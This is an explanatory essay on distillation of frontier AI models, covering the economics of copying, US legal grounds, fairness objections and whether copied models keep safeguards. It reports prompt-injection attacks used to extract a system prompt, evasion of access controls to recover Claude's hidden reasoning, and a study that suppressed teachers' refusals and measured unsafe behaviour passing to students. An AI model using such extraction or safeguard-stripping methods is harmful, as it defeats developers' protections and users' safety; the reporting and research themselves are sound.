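Research managers have long relied more on lead time than on patents. In the 1980s, Richard Levin and colleagues surveyed about 650 managers at American companies, who generally rated lead time and good sales and service above patents for protecting a new product. Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh reported similar results in 2000 from a survey of nearly 1,500 manufacturing laboratories. On average, the managers judged that lead time and secrecy had each effectively protected about half of their new products, and patents about a third.

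These surveys suggest that an industry can do plenty of research without a strong legal right to stop imitation. But they covered manufacturers, whose competitors often need years to build a factory and bring an imitation to market. AI developers may keep a lead for only a few months, so being first may protect them less.

The surveys also found that complementary assets were important. These are the things besides the invention that a company needs to profit from it, such as factories, sales staff and customer support. The economist David Teece made the idea well known in 1986, partly through the example of EMI, the British company that introduced the CT scanner. The machine was so complicated that hospitals needed training and servicing, and EMI lost the market to companies like General Electric that were better at providing them. In the formula, complementary assets raise b, the monthly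 profit after the lead is gone.

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for investors, argues that Anthropic has strong complementary assets. It estimates that a benchmark lead has a half-life of 6 to 12 months, while the cost of switching suppliers lasts longer. According to PitchBook, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had 54% of the market for coding by large organisations. It had also become part of these customers' systems for testing and releasing software and complying with regulations, and a competing open-weight model would not replace those integrations.

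How long this protection lasts depends on whether customers can use what they have learned with another model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a business that adapts one developer's model for its users and may later switch to a new competitor's. The business tends to stay if its experience is useful only with the first model, but is harder for the first developer to keep if that experience works just as well with the second.

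Some experience clearly carries over. Cursor built its Composer 2 coding agent on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, even though PitchBook considers Anthropic most secure in the coding market. A large bank with years of approvals and internal tools built around Claude would probably find it harder to switch. PitchBook also wrote before Kimi K3 came out, so its view had not yet been tested against a free model that performed close to the frontier.

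Developers can also protect themselves technically. Anthropic's early estimate is that its new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90% or more. If that is right, Anthropic has regained some of the secrecy that the surveyed manufacturers valued. That would reduce the commercial need for new laws, at least for copying through Anthropic's own services.

### Free-riding is not always harmful

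The law professor Mark Lemley criticised the usual complaint about free-riding in "Property, Intellectual Property, and Free Riding" (2005). He argued that innovators need to earn enough to cover their costs, including a reasonable return for risk, but don't need to capture all the value they create. People often benefit from each other's efforts without paying. For example, people plant flowers in their front gardens even though they can't charge passers-by for enjoying them.

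In the hypothetical example, a developer with a 12-month lead has $4.4 billion more than it needs to break even. Competitors and customers could take some of that without stopping the research. Lemley's argument is a good answer to the claim that "free-riding" proves harm, but it would not help a developer whose lead had fallen to four months.

Sharing can also be good for society while leaving companies with too little reason to invest. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026) models robot makers that improve their products by deploying robots and learning from the data. Society is better off when they pool their data, as long as more data still improves the robots. But each company deploys too few robots because it ignores how much its data helps its competitor.

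Whether pooling makes the companies invest more or less depends on how quickly the value of extra data declines. If there is still a lot to learn, pooling can increase investment because each new machine becomes more useful. If a company has already learned nearly everything from its competitor's data, it has little reason to gather its own. Distillation differs because the data flows mostly one way and the teacher's developer has not agreed to share it. Even so, the pooling model shows that a rule that increases investment can make the public worse off.

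### Does competition encourage research?

Competition can increase research as well as reduce it. Arrow argued that a monopolist may have less reason to innovate than a company in a competitive market, because profits from its new product partly replace profits it was already making. A developer with a competitor a few months behind can't keep selling the same model for long. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's IPO prospectus, that Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors if it fails to use AI to build better AI.

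Seeing a competitor's work can also speed up progress. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) examines competitions in which participants could see the leading solutions during some phases but not others. The open phases produced about 2.3 times as many new records as the closed ones. But many of those records may have been small improvements on someone else's idea, and entering a competition costs far less than training a frontier model. The result suggests access helps followers improve on an advance, but it doesn't show who would pay for the next one if it cost billions.

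The market for computer processors provides some evidence on the other side. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of economic research, describes a study that modelled competition between Intel and AMD and then simulated the market with Intel alone. In the simulation, Intel innovated more as a monopolist, because it still had to persuade people with older computers to upgrade and could charge them more for doing so.

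Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon estimated in a 2011 study that processor quality would have improved only 4.2% faster without AMD, but that higher prices would have cost consumers $12 billion a year. Part of their explanation fits AI poorly. Someone who owns an old processor can keep using it without paying again, whereas Claude's paying customers must keep paying for tokens or a subscription. A monopoly AI developer would therefore be under less pressure to keep improving its models than Intel would have been without AMD.

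More frontier research isn't necessarily better. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) draws on economic models of patent races, in which companies may spend too much because each wants to reach the prize first. It adds a risk of disaster that everyone shares, so a developer that speeds up doesn't bear all of the danger it creates. Someone who takes this risk seriously might welcome a weaker incentive to race. Arrow's argument explains why developers may do too little research, but a race for a very large prize can lead them to do too much. Nobody knows which effect is stronger in AI.

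### Revenue and spending in 2026

Anthropic's accounts show little sign that copying has stopped it from investing. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported revenue of $17 billion for July to September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion from investors and still held $131 billion. Investors who provided that much presumably don't expect copying to wipe out their returns.

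The same accounts contain some warning signs. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, and Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. It also reported that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may have contributed.

That $600 million is about 3% of what revenue would otherwise have been. It is a poor measure of the damage from copying because it includes discounts that Anthropic might have offered anyway but leaves out customers who moved to a cheaper model or never signed up for Claude.

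Anthropic's slower growth and operating loss have explanations that don't involve China. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown partly on unpopular Opus models, OpenAI's impressive Astra model and customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data when they use Fable. He also mentions claims that people use less AI in the summer. Anthropic attributed its loss mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts, and its costs included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

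Anthropic warns investors about distillation in its prospectus. According to Zhou's summary in *The China Clause* (2026), the company says that attempts to copy its models could make them less distinctive and help competitors launch cheaper products. Companies have legal reasons to list almost anything that might hurt them, so the warning shows that Anthropic considers the harm possible, but not how likely or how large it would be.

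### Prices and customers

Chinese models are much cheaper for customers. At the July 2026 prices Gordon reported, a company that needed a billion output tokens a month would pay $50,000 for Fable 5, $15,000 for Kimi K3 or $870 for DeepSeek's V4. The real savings could be smaller, because a weaker model may need more attempts or write longer answers to finish the same task.

Some US companies have already moved part of their work to Chinese models. DoorDash, the food-delivery company, uses Kimi for what it calls "lower-level work", and its chief technology officer said this had improved quality and cut costs. In mid-July, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese. But OpenRouter appeals to people who compare prices and switch, and its rankings leave out companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

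Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that Chinese open models now handle most of the world's AI work. This is difficult to verify because many companies run such models on their own computers, so nobody sees the total. Even if the claim is true, US developers could still earn most of the revenue, because the cheapest Chinese models cost so little.

Anthropic is fairly exposed to this kind of competition. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), most of the company's revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, and a smaller part from subscriptions. Customers who pay by the token can send simple tasks to a cheaper model and keep Claude for the hard ones.

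*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario in which a frontier training run costs $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030, while a developer can reach an older, "good enough" level of ability for about $5 million. Most customers choose the cheaper models, so the frontier companies have to recover their costs from the minority who need the best models or accept the thin profits of the mass market.

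This scenario is hypothetical, and distillation is only one of its causes. The $5 million covers further training of an open-weight model that someone else has already paid to build. Even if Chinese developers stopped copying, much of the pressure on prices would remain as long as they kept releasing strong models for free.

The stock market's reaction to Kimi K3 also suggests that free models are a threat even without copying. Shares in Z.ai, a Chinese competitor of Moonshot, fell by almost 30% the day after the announcement, further than SoftBank's. US agencies have accused Z.ai of distillation too, so it was hardly a victim of copying in the way Anthropic might be. Its investors may have worried about how Z.ai would make money when a better model was available for free.

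### Why continued investment does not prove that copying is harmless

A company can lose money to copying and still find research worthwhile, as the hypothetical developer does when its lead shrinks from 12 months to 7. We can't measure the harm because we don't know how much Anthropic and OpenAI would have invested if nobody had copied them.

Current spending also depends on expected future revenue. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, calculates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recover what it has committed to spend on computing. Four quarters like the last one would bring in $68 billion. If cheap models hold down prices before revenue has grown enough, Anthropic may have to cut its research, and the cuts could come years after the copying that contributed to them.

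Investors may also expect technical defences or new laws to make copying harder soon. In that case, their confidence is weak evidence of what would happen if copying continued freely. And if they believe the first company to build a much more powerful AI will earn an enormous profit, they may keep paying for research while today's models lose money.

Any damage might appear first at smaller, less prominent companies. Anthropic can survive with only a short lead over copiers because it has $131 billion available. A smaller developer with a promising idea may decide that six months of sales would not repay its investors and never build the model, a loss that would go unnoticed. Yet smaller developers also gain from copying. Interconnects reports that most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. A strict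 ban might protect their future products from copying but also make those products harder to build.

Changes in how US companies divide research spending between skills would be better evidence. Chinese developers have concentrated on copying Claude's coding and tool-use abilities, so if copying discourages research, US companies should be shifting money towards skills that are harder to copy. They don't publish their research budgets in enough detail to check this. Anthropic's continued emphasis on Claude Code suggests it still finds coding worth the expense, although it might have invested more without the copying.

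### Who gains from cheaper models?

When a customer switches from Fable at $50 per million output tokens to a model at $15, Anthropic loses revenue and the customer saves $35 per million tokens. That saving is a transfer from Anthropic to the customer, so it doesn't make society poorer. If the lower price also attracts people who couldn't afford Fable, their benefit is a gain to society. The public loses when lower returns reduce the amount of useful research, and that loss can be much larger than the gain.

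Suppose, again with invented numbers, that cheap copies bring $1 billion of benefit to new users, while the next frontier model would be worth $20 billion to the public beyond its cost. Copying would do more harm than good if it created more than a 5% chance that nobody built the next model. A delay would do less damage than a cancellation, so the threshold would be higher in practice. People who disagree about copying may differ only in their estimates of this probability.

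Many US companies emphasise the gains. More than 60 of them, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter warning that "premature restrictions" on open-weight AI could "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", according to eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained*. *AI Essentials*, by Engine, a group that represents start-ups, calls open models generally good for start-ups and innovation. Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) reports that Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, would "do nothing" about Chinese distillation and suggested that America could have its own distillation regime.

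These supporters have their own interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and many start-ups save money by using those models. But the start-ups' customers may share in the savings, and lower prices are no less of a benefit to everyone else because a company also gains from them.

Just Security, by contrast, argues that Chinese laboratories that copy US models and release the results provide "a large-scale subsidy of the global AI market at U.S. developers' expense". Maldonado, in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, worries that foreign competitors will close the gap by taking advantage of billions of dollars of American research. Neither estimates how much research the US would lose as a result. A subsidy also has recipients, and some of them here are American companies like DoorDash.

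Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, relies little on the commercial argument. In a July 2026 Anthropic statement, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed a ban on Chinese ones. He wrote that a ban would protect US AI companies from competition, which had never been his goal. He still wants the government to act against industrial-scale distillation, but because distillation helps China's government, not because it costs Anthropic sales.

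Some commentators see benefits in cheap models but still want to act against some copying. American Action Forum's *AI Distillation* expects that some businesses will find cheaper models good enough for most of their needs, and warns that broad limits on distillation could slow innovation. It would restrict only companies that obtain proprietary capabilities without permission. Fedasiuk would punish the fraud involved in large distillation campaigns, but argues that making all US models impossible to distil would protect two or three frontier companies and harm every other developer.

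Guan, in a legal article on distillation, argues that uncertainty about the law already discourages investment in frontier research, but that rewards for innovation should not become lasting monopolies on information. Drug patents, for example, block direct copies for years, after which anyone may make a cheaper version. American Action Forum estimates that generic and similar medicines saved the US $467 billion in 2024. An AI developer may need only months of protection to recover its costs, so Arrow's argument supports delaying copies but not preventing them forever.

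## Is learning from a competitor's model unlawful or unfair?

Under current US law, training on a competitor's outputs is probably not illegal in itself. A developer that gets those outputs through false accounts or stolen credentials has a much weaker legal defense. No US court has published a decision on distillation, so lawyers have to argue from cases about insurance quotes, police databases and scraped websites.

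Variant's *License to Distill*, a legal analysis by an investment firm that regards distillation as a check on the largest AI companies, separates how a distiller got access from what it did with the answers. The main legal grounds are:

| Legal ground | What the provider must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | It owns a protected work, and the distiller copied it | Model outputs usually have no human author |
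| Patent | The distiller used a patented invention | Answers don't contain the invention |
| Trade secrets | It took reasonable steps to protect valuable secret information, and the distiller obtained or used it improperly | The provider sells the answers and keeps the weights |
| Breach of contract | The distiller agreed to the terms and broke them, causing damage | Courts may not enforce the terms, or the distiller may never have agreed to them |
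| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The distiller used a computer without authorisation and, in a civil case, caused at least $5,000 of loss | Breaking the terms of service is generally not enough |

### Copyright and patents

Copyright protects human expression, and the US Copyright Office has repeatedly refused to recognize copyright in purely AI-generated text. Anthropic's terms give its customers whatever rights exist in Claude's outputs. If Anthropic sued for copyright infringement over those outputs, it would therefore be suing over text that it doesn't own and that may have no owner.

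The developer could instead claim copyright in the weights and argue that the outputs derive from them, as a film derives from a novel. But the training process sets the weights, and copyright does not cover processes or methods. The question is not fully settled, because the legal scholars Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo have argued that the person who builds a model or requests an output can often count as the output's author.

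Even with a valid copyright, Anthropic would face a fair-use defence. Fair use allows some copying without permission, depending partly on whether the copy has a new purpose or replaces the original. The most helpful case for Anthropic is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. The court rejected a fair-use defence from Ross, a start-up that had copied a competitor's summaries of legal rulings to train its own search tool. But people had written those summaries, and the judge limited the decision to non-generative AI. Ross's appeal was still undecided when Variant wrote.

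A patent suit is no more promising. A patent owner has to show that someone used the patented invention, and Sokhansanj points out that distillation does not by itself copy a patented implementation or carry out a patented method. He adds that the frontier developers haven't claimed that it does.

### Can a capability be a trade secret?

US trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily find it out, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Competitors may not acquire it by "improper means", which include theft and misrepresentation, but they may study a product to learn how it works, which is called reverse engineering.

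A frontier model's weights and training methods easily qualify as trade secrets, but a competitor who distills the model gets only its answers. Sokhansanj says these are hard to call secret when anyone with an account can request them. Maldonado agrees that outputs are not trade secrets, although she wants the government to act against distillation campaigns.

The opposing view is that the secret is the capability as a whole. IAPS suggests that capabilities extracted in aggregate may meet the legal definition of a trade secret, but admits that this would be a novel interpretation. Tishler (2026) argues in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that someone who buys a machine and takes it apart is studying something its maker chose to release, while a distiller is trying to reconstruct what a developer held back by offering only controlled access to its model.

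The best precedent for this view is *Compulife v. Newman*. Compulife's website gave life insurance quotes from its database to the public. Its competitors used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days, which would have taken a person thousands of hours. In 2020, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit held that collecting quotes this way could be improper even though every quote was public, because "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could".

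Sokhansanj says the court let the claim proceed. In 2024 the same court went further and upheld a judgment against the competitors, according to the law firm Proskauer's summary, *Court Rules That Scraping of Public Data by Competitor Constitutes Trade Secret Misappropriation*. McCarthy criticized the 2020 decision in *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring*, noting that it was the first from a federal appeals court in over five years to expand the liability of web scrapers.

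Tishler seems too confident that a court could easily apply *Compulife* to distillation. Compulife's secret was its database, and the bot recovered a large part of it, entry by entry. Collecting Claude's answers, however many, does not recover its weights. The student model has different weights that produce somewhat similar behaviour, so a court would have to treat the behaviour as a proxy for the secret, and Variant notes that no court has done so.

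A large number of requests is also weaker evidence of wrongdoing in Anthropic's case, because Anthropic sells API access for software to use automatically, whereas Compulife's website was for people comparing insurance. A million requests from one customer may be ordinary business. The Eleventh Circuit's decisions also don't bind the courts in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, because it covers only Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

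A provider would also have to prove what the competitor did with the answers. Tishler expects some defendants to say they used another model only to check their own model's outputs. Elon Musk testified that this is standard practice. Checking and distilling can look much the same to the provider, since both involve large numbers of structured requests. Anthropic may have better evidence than most providers, because some of the developers it accuses used Claude to work on their training systems.

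Courts require trade-secret claims to be specific. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that a federal judge twice dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had hired xAI employees to obtain xAI's secrets. The judge held that asking a new employee about past work does not amount to encouraging theft.

### The lawsuits over prompting

The case that came closest to testing these ideas began in February 2025, when the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, for trade-secret theft, breach of contract and unauthorised computer access, as Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) reported. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway used stolen credentials to gain access and then made dozens of "prompt injection" attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model ignore its instructions. The alleged aim was to obtain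 the system prompt, the hidden text that sets out how the model should behave. Pathway replied that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret.

OpenEvidence dropped the case after another competitor, Doximity, bought Pathway, so no court decided who was right. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) says this left the main issues unresolved, including whether information is "readily ascertainable" if someone can extract it from a model with the right prompt. OpenEvidence settled a similar suit against Veracity Health, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). Its remaining suit, against Doximity, may still produce a ruling.

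Even a win for OpenEvidence would be of limited help to Anthropic. A competitor that extracts a system prompt gets the whole secret in one fixed text, while a distiller has no such text to extract.

### Do the reasoning traces change the answer?

Sokhansanj based his view partly on the assumption that distillers cannot get a model's full nonpublic reasoning. He wrote in July 2026 that the case would be different if they could, but that there was "no evidence" of this.

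In February, OpenAI told Congress in a letter quoted by Computer Weekly that Chinese actors had "moved beyond" extracting reasoning to more sophisticated methods.

In September, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had recovered Claude's hidden reasoning. If that is correct, Sokhansanj's assumption no longer holds for those two companies, and the trade-secret claim against them is stronger by his own test. Anthropic deliberately hides the reasoning, competitors want it because it is hidden, and DeepSeek and Moonshot would have obtained it by deceiving both Anthropic and its systems.

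The claim could still fail. A defendant might argue that Anthropic's precautions were not reasonable if the same trick kept working, or that a trace about one customer's bug reveals little about how Anthropic trains its models. A court might also treat these traces differently from what Alibaba collected, because Alibaba's prompts made Claude write out its reasoning in its visible answer, which looks more like ordinary output.

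The September findings therefore weaken Sokhansanj's legal argument more than his policy proposal. He wants the government to focus on companies that evade access controls, and using false accounts to extract hidden reasoning is a clear example of such evasion.

### What the terms forbid

Distillers most obviously breach the provider's terms. Anthropic's terms, as Variant quotes them, bar customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Its consumer and commercial terms both contain such a ban and also forbid helping others do the same. According to Tishler, OpenAI prohibits using outputs to develop "imitation frontier AI models". PPC Land's *Legal experts warn AI terms of service may prove unenforceable in court* includes Google among the companies that restrict the use of their models and outputs, typically by banning the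 creation of competing models.

Anthropic's wording covers far more than distillation. Claude can write software, answer legal questions and analyse data, so many of Anthropic's customers arguably sell something that competes with it.

Customers click a button to accept a model developer's terms of use, and courts routinely treat that as a valid agreement. Courts are less certain to enforce the terms' ban on competing. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that they would. They found that developers had suspended some accounts but had never sued for damages or an order to stop.

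One obstacle to a contract claim is preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state-law claims in the areas it governs. Copyright is federal law and contract is state law, so a court may throw out a contract claim that is really an attempt to control copying, even when the copied material has no copyright. This happened in 2024 when X, formerly Twitter, sued the data company Bright Data for scraping posts. X's users owned the posts, and the judge held that X could not use standard terms to give itself an owner's power to exclude others. Anthropic could face the same objection, because it too gives users the rights to the content and then limits what they can do with it.

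Most contract claims, however, survive preemption because the plaintiff must show that the defendant itself made a promise and broke it. The leading cases in which such claims were preempted also involved free public websites, whereas Anthropic's API customers pay for the service. A claim based on a negotiated contract between two companies would be even less likely to be preempted.

Anthropic has weakened its own position in its defense against Reddit, which sued it for scraping the site in violation of Reddit's user agreement. Anthropic argued that federal copyright law displaced Reddit's claims. A federal judge rejected this argument in March 2026, but only for deciding which court should hear the case, and Anthropic has since raised it again in state court. If it wins there, distillers will be able to cite the decision against Anthropic's own terms.

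A contract also binds only those who agreed to it. SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought Claude transcripts from data vendors, may never have accepted Anthropic's terms for those conversations. An American start-up that trains on a Chinese open-weight model may not have accepted them either. Trade-secret law can cover a later user who "had reason to know" that someone had obtained a secret improperly, but Tishler finds it unclear how this would apply to weights that anyone can download.

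The terms about access are easier to enforce. Anthropic requires customers to give accurate account information and forbids them from sharing credentials, reselling access without approval or bypassing its protections. Because these rules govern conduct, they are less likely to be preempted. Anthropic would still have to show that the improper access itself caused damage, which X failed to do. Unpaid bills from stolen credit cards would be a clear example of such damage.

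### Do the terms restrict competition?

A company may generally refuse to deal with a competitor, but selling to everyone on the condition that no buyer competes is more suspect. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn*, customers alleged that LinkedIn gave potential competitors access to its API only if they promised not to build competing products. In 2024, a judge ruled that this, if true, could amount to illegal monopolisation, but he said the actual agreements might not contain such a promise.

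A distiller that relied on this argument would have to show that the ban harms competition in the overall market more than it helps. That is difficult to show against one developer among several, especially when customers can download a free model instead. The argument would be stronger if all the leading developers used similar bans, because a start-up could not then avoid the restriction by switching from Claude to GPT. The bans might still be lawful if they encourage research by protecting the developers' lead.

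Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be less willing to enforce terms that restrict competition than terms that forbid harmful uses. They argue that such restrictions create a kind of copyright where none should exist, and that legislators should decide which uses of AI to forbid. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) propose, among other measures, penalties for companies that accumulate unenforceable terms, presumably because customers may obey a clause that no court would uphold.

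### When does evasion become hacking?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what the user is authorised to reach. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. This broke his department's rules, but he had a valid login and was entitled to see the records. The Court held that his improper purpose did not make the search a violation of the CFAA.

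On that reasoning, a customer with a valid account who trains a competing model on Claude's answers breaks a contract but probably doesn't violate the CFAA. But if Anthropic has banned a developer and it returns under a false name, courts in scraping cases have accepted that this can count as access without authorisation.

The case for a CFAA violation is clearer when credentials are stolen. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the CFAA convictions of people who had used others' credentials to get protected records from a public state website. According to Anthropic, the proxy resellers that serve Chinese developers often use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. The resellers are the obvious defendants, and to convict a developer, a prosecutor would have to connect it to their use of the stolen keys.

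In a civil case, Anthropic must also prove at least $5,000 of loss. Some courts count only harm to the computer systems, while others also count the cost of investigating an intrusion and strengthening defences. Anthropic could easily reach $5,000 under the broader rule but might fail under the narrower one, since requests to Claude don't damage the servers.

The CFAA is probably the best legal tool against the campaigns Anthropic describes, but it may not be much use against companies in China. Variant expects that US companies could win judgments against them but would rarely collect. This is one reason the US companies have asked the US government for sanctions.

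### The reciprocity objection

Many people think it is unfair for AI companies to object when competitors copy their models, regardless of the law. The companies that object trained their own models on other people's writing and software, often without asking, and used published research, including Google's work on distillation. Henderson and Lemley, quoted by SpicyIP (2025), an Indian blog on intellectual property, see "a certain hypocrisy" in companies that call training on the public's data fair use and then try to stop others from doing the same to them.

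Chinese critics make a similar point. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes an expert, Tian Feng, who accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused of distillation three months after the article appeared.

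The accused companies set conditions of their own. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires larger businesses that sell access to the model to negotiate a separate agreement. So Moonshot also believes that it may limit what competitors do with its own work.

### Fair use, deception and replacement

US developers can reply that the judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* accepted that training on books was fair use. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with the authors concerned the pirated copies. Lemley and Casey (2021) had argued in *Fair Learning* that machine-learning systems should generally be free to train on copyrighted material, partly because broad access to data makes them better.

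This reply defends Anthropic's past conduct but weakens its present complaint. If Claude may learn from a novel without the novelist's permission, it is hard to see why Kimi may not learn from Claude's answers, which probably have no copyright. But *Bartz* also treats how a developer acquires material as a separate question from whether its model may learn from it. A distiller that pays for its tokens is like a developer that buys the books it trains on, while a distiller that uses stolen API keys is closer to a developer that downloads books from a pirate library.

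A better reply is that the real wrong is deception. Fedasiuk takes this view, and Anthropic now includes secrecy in its definition of illicit distillation and says fraud typically makes such distillation possible. Past copying by US companies would not excuse stolen credit cards, which harm people outside the dispute. Nor would it excuse Moonshot and DeepSeek for allegedly passing their own customers' conversations to Claude in secret. Those conversations included confidential company documents and live credentials, and the customers had no way of knowing that a foreign company was receiving them.

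The reply is weaker when the only deception is a false name. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so a Chinese developer can't buy access honestly, even for purposes that Anthropic would allow elsewhere. Whether evading that rule is wrong depends partly on whether the rule is justified. Reddit has also accused Anthropic of bypassing technical safeguards and misrepresenting its compliance with Reddit's rules. No court has decided whether the accusation is true, but if it is, the charge of hypocrisy applies to deception too.

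The remaining reply is based on the copy's purpose. Variant observes that a distilled model competes directly with Claude, while a chatbot doesn't replace the books it learned from in the same way. Few people who want to read a novel would ask Claude for a summary instead of buying the book, but a company can easily send its coding work to Kimi instead of Claude.

Whether a model competes with its sources matters in fair-use law and seems morally relevant too, but it doesn't neatly separate distillation from other training. Chatbots can replace some of the people they learned from, such as people who write programming guides and reference articles. Some distilled models, such as a small tool for cleaning up PDFs, hardly compete with Claude. Companies also routinely study each other's products in order to replace them, which is why trade-secret law permits reverse engineering. Anthropic has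 a stronger complaint against Moonshot than a novelist has against Anthropic, but a programmer who used to earn a living from tutorials could make much the same complaint about Claude.

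## Do copied models lose their safeguards, and does that add to the danger?

Copied models usually lack the originals' safeguards, but this adds little danger by itself. A Chinese developer that built its model without copying Claude would not have had Claude's safeguards either, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Copying adds to the danger mainly by making a harmful capability publicly available sooner, and nobody has measured how much sooner.

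### Which safeguards could a student model learn?

Anthropic claims that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep their teachers' safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum similarly claims that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but learn "little, if any" of their teachers' safety training. Neither organization gives measurements, but the way safeguards work makes the claim plausible.

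Much of a commercial model's protection lies outside the model. Separate programs called classifiers screen requests and answers, and the provider monitors accounts and bans users who misuse the service. These measures work only while the developer controls access to the model, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A student model trained on Claude's answers does not acquire these protections. A Chinese developer could build similar ones for its own service, but they would not cover copies that people download and run themselves.

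Refusals are different because the model learns them in training. A student that trains on enough refusals will learn to refuse too. But distillers mostly want code and reasoning, so they have little reason to ask harmful questions and would probably discard any refusals they received. Their training data then consists almost entirely of examples in which the teacher helps.

Developers can copy restrictions when they want them. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek used accounts to ask Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects. Chinese models do learn such restrictions. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese, at a rate similar to DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI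 had tested. A model's weak safeguards against misuse for hacking or bioweapons therefore partly reflect what its developer chose to train.

### What harmless-looking answers can pass on

A teacher model can affect a student model's safety even through answers unrelated to harm. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured this effect with two small open models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They altered each teacher's internal calculations to suppress its refusals at increasing strengths. At each strength, the teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless questions, and the researchers trained a student from the same model family on the answers. They then gave teachers and students 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the responses.

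The table shows how many of the 100 requests received an unsafe response.

| Suppression of the teacher's refusals | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Mild | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| Moderate | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| Strong | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| Strongest | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

To express how much of the damage reached the student, König and colleagues used a transfer ratio:

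transfer ratio = (student's unsafe responses − control student's) / (altered teacher's unsafe responses − unaltered teacher's)

The control student learned from the unaltered teacher. At the strongest setting, the Qwen2.5 student picked up 61% of its teacher's loss of safety: (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61. The Llama-2 students remained safe until their teacher had almost stopped refusing requests, and then picked up 25% to 32% of its loss of safety. The lower figure is more reliable, because 19% of the Llama-2 teacher's outputs were garbled at the strongest setting.

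This experiment doesn't test Anthropic's claim directly, since nobody has switched off Claude's refusals. The two control students are the closest match to distilling Claude, because they learned from the harmless answers of an ordinary, safe teacher. They gave unsafe responses to only 2 and 6 of the 100 requests, so distillation doesn't necessarily destroy safeguards that a student already has. A commercial developer trains on far more data, though, and the result might not hold at that scale.

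The hidden transfer may also fail when the teacher and student have different base models, according to earlier research that König and colleagues cite. In that case, training Kimi on Claude's answers about code wouldn't give it Claude's caution. The risk is greater when a developer uses its own large, poorly safeguarded model to train smaller ones in the same family, because the training data would look harmless.

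A safeguarded model's refusals don't fully prevent its dangerous knowledge from passing to other models. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open model on a safeguarded model's outputs can increase the open model's harmful capabilities.

### How good are Chinese models' safeguards?

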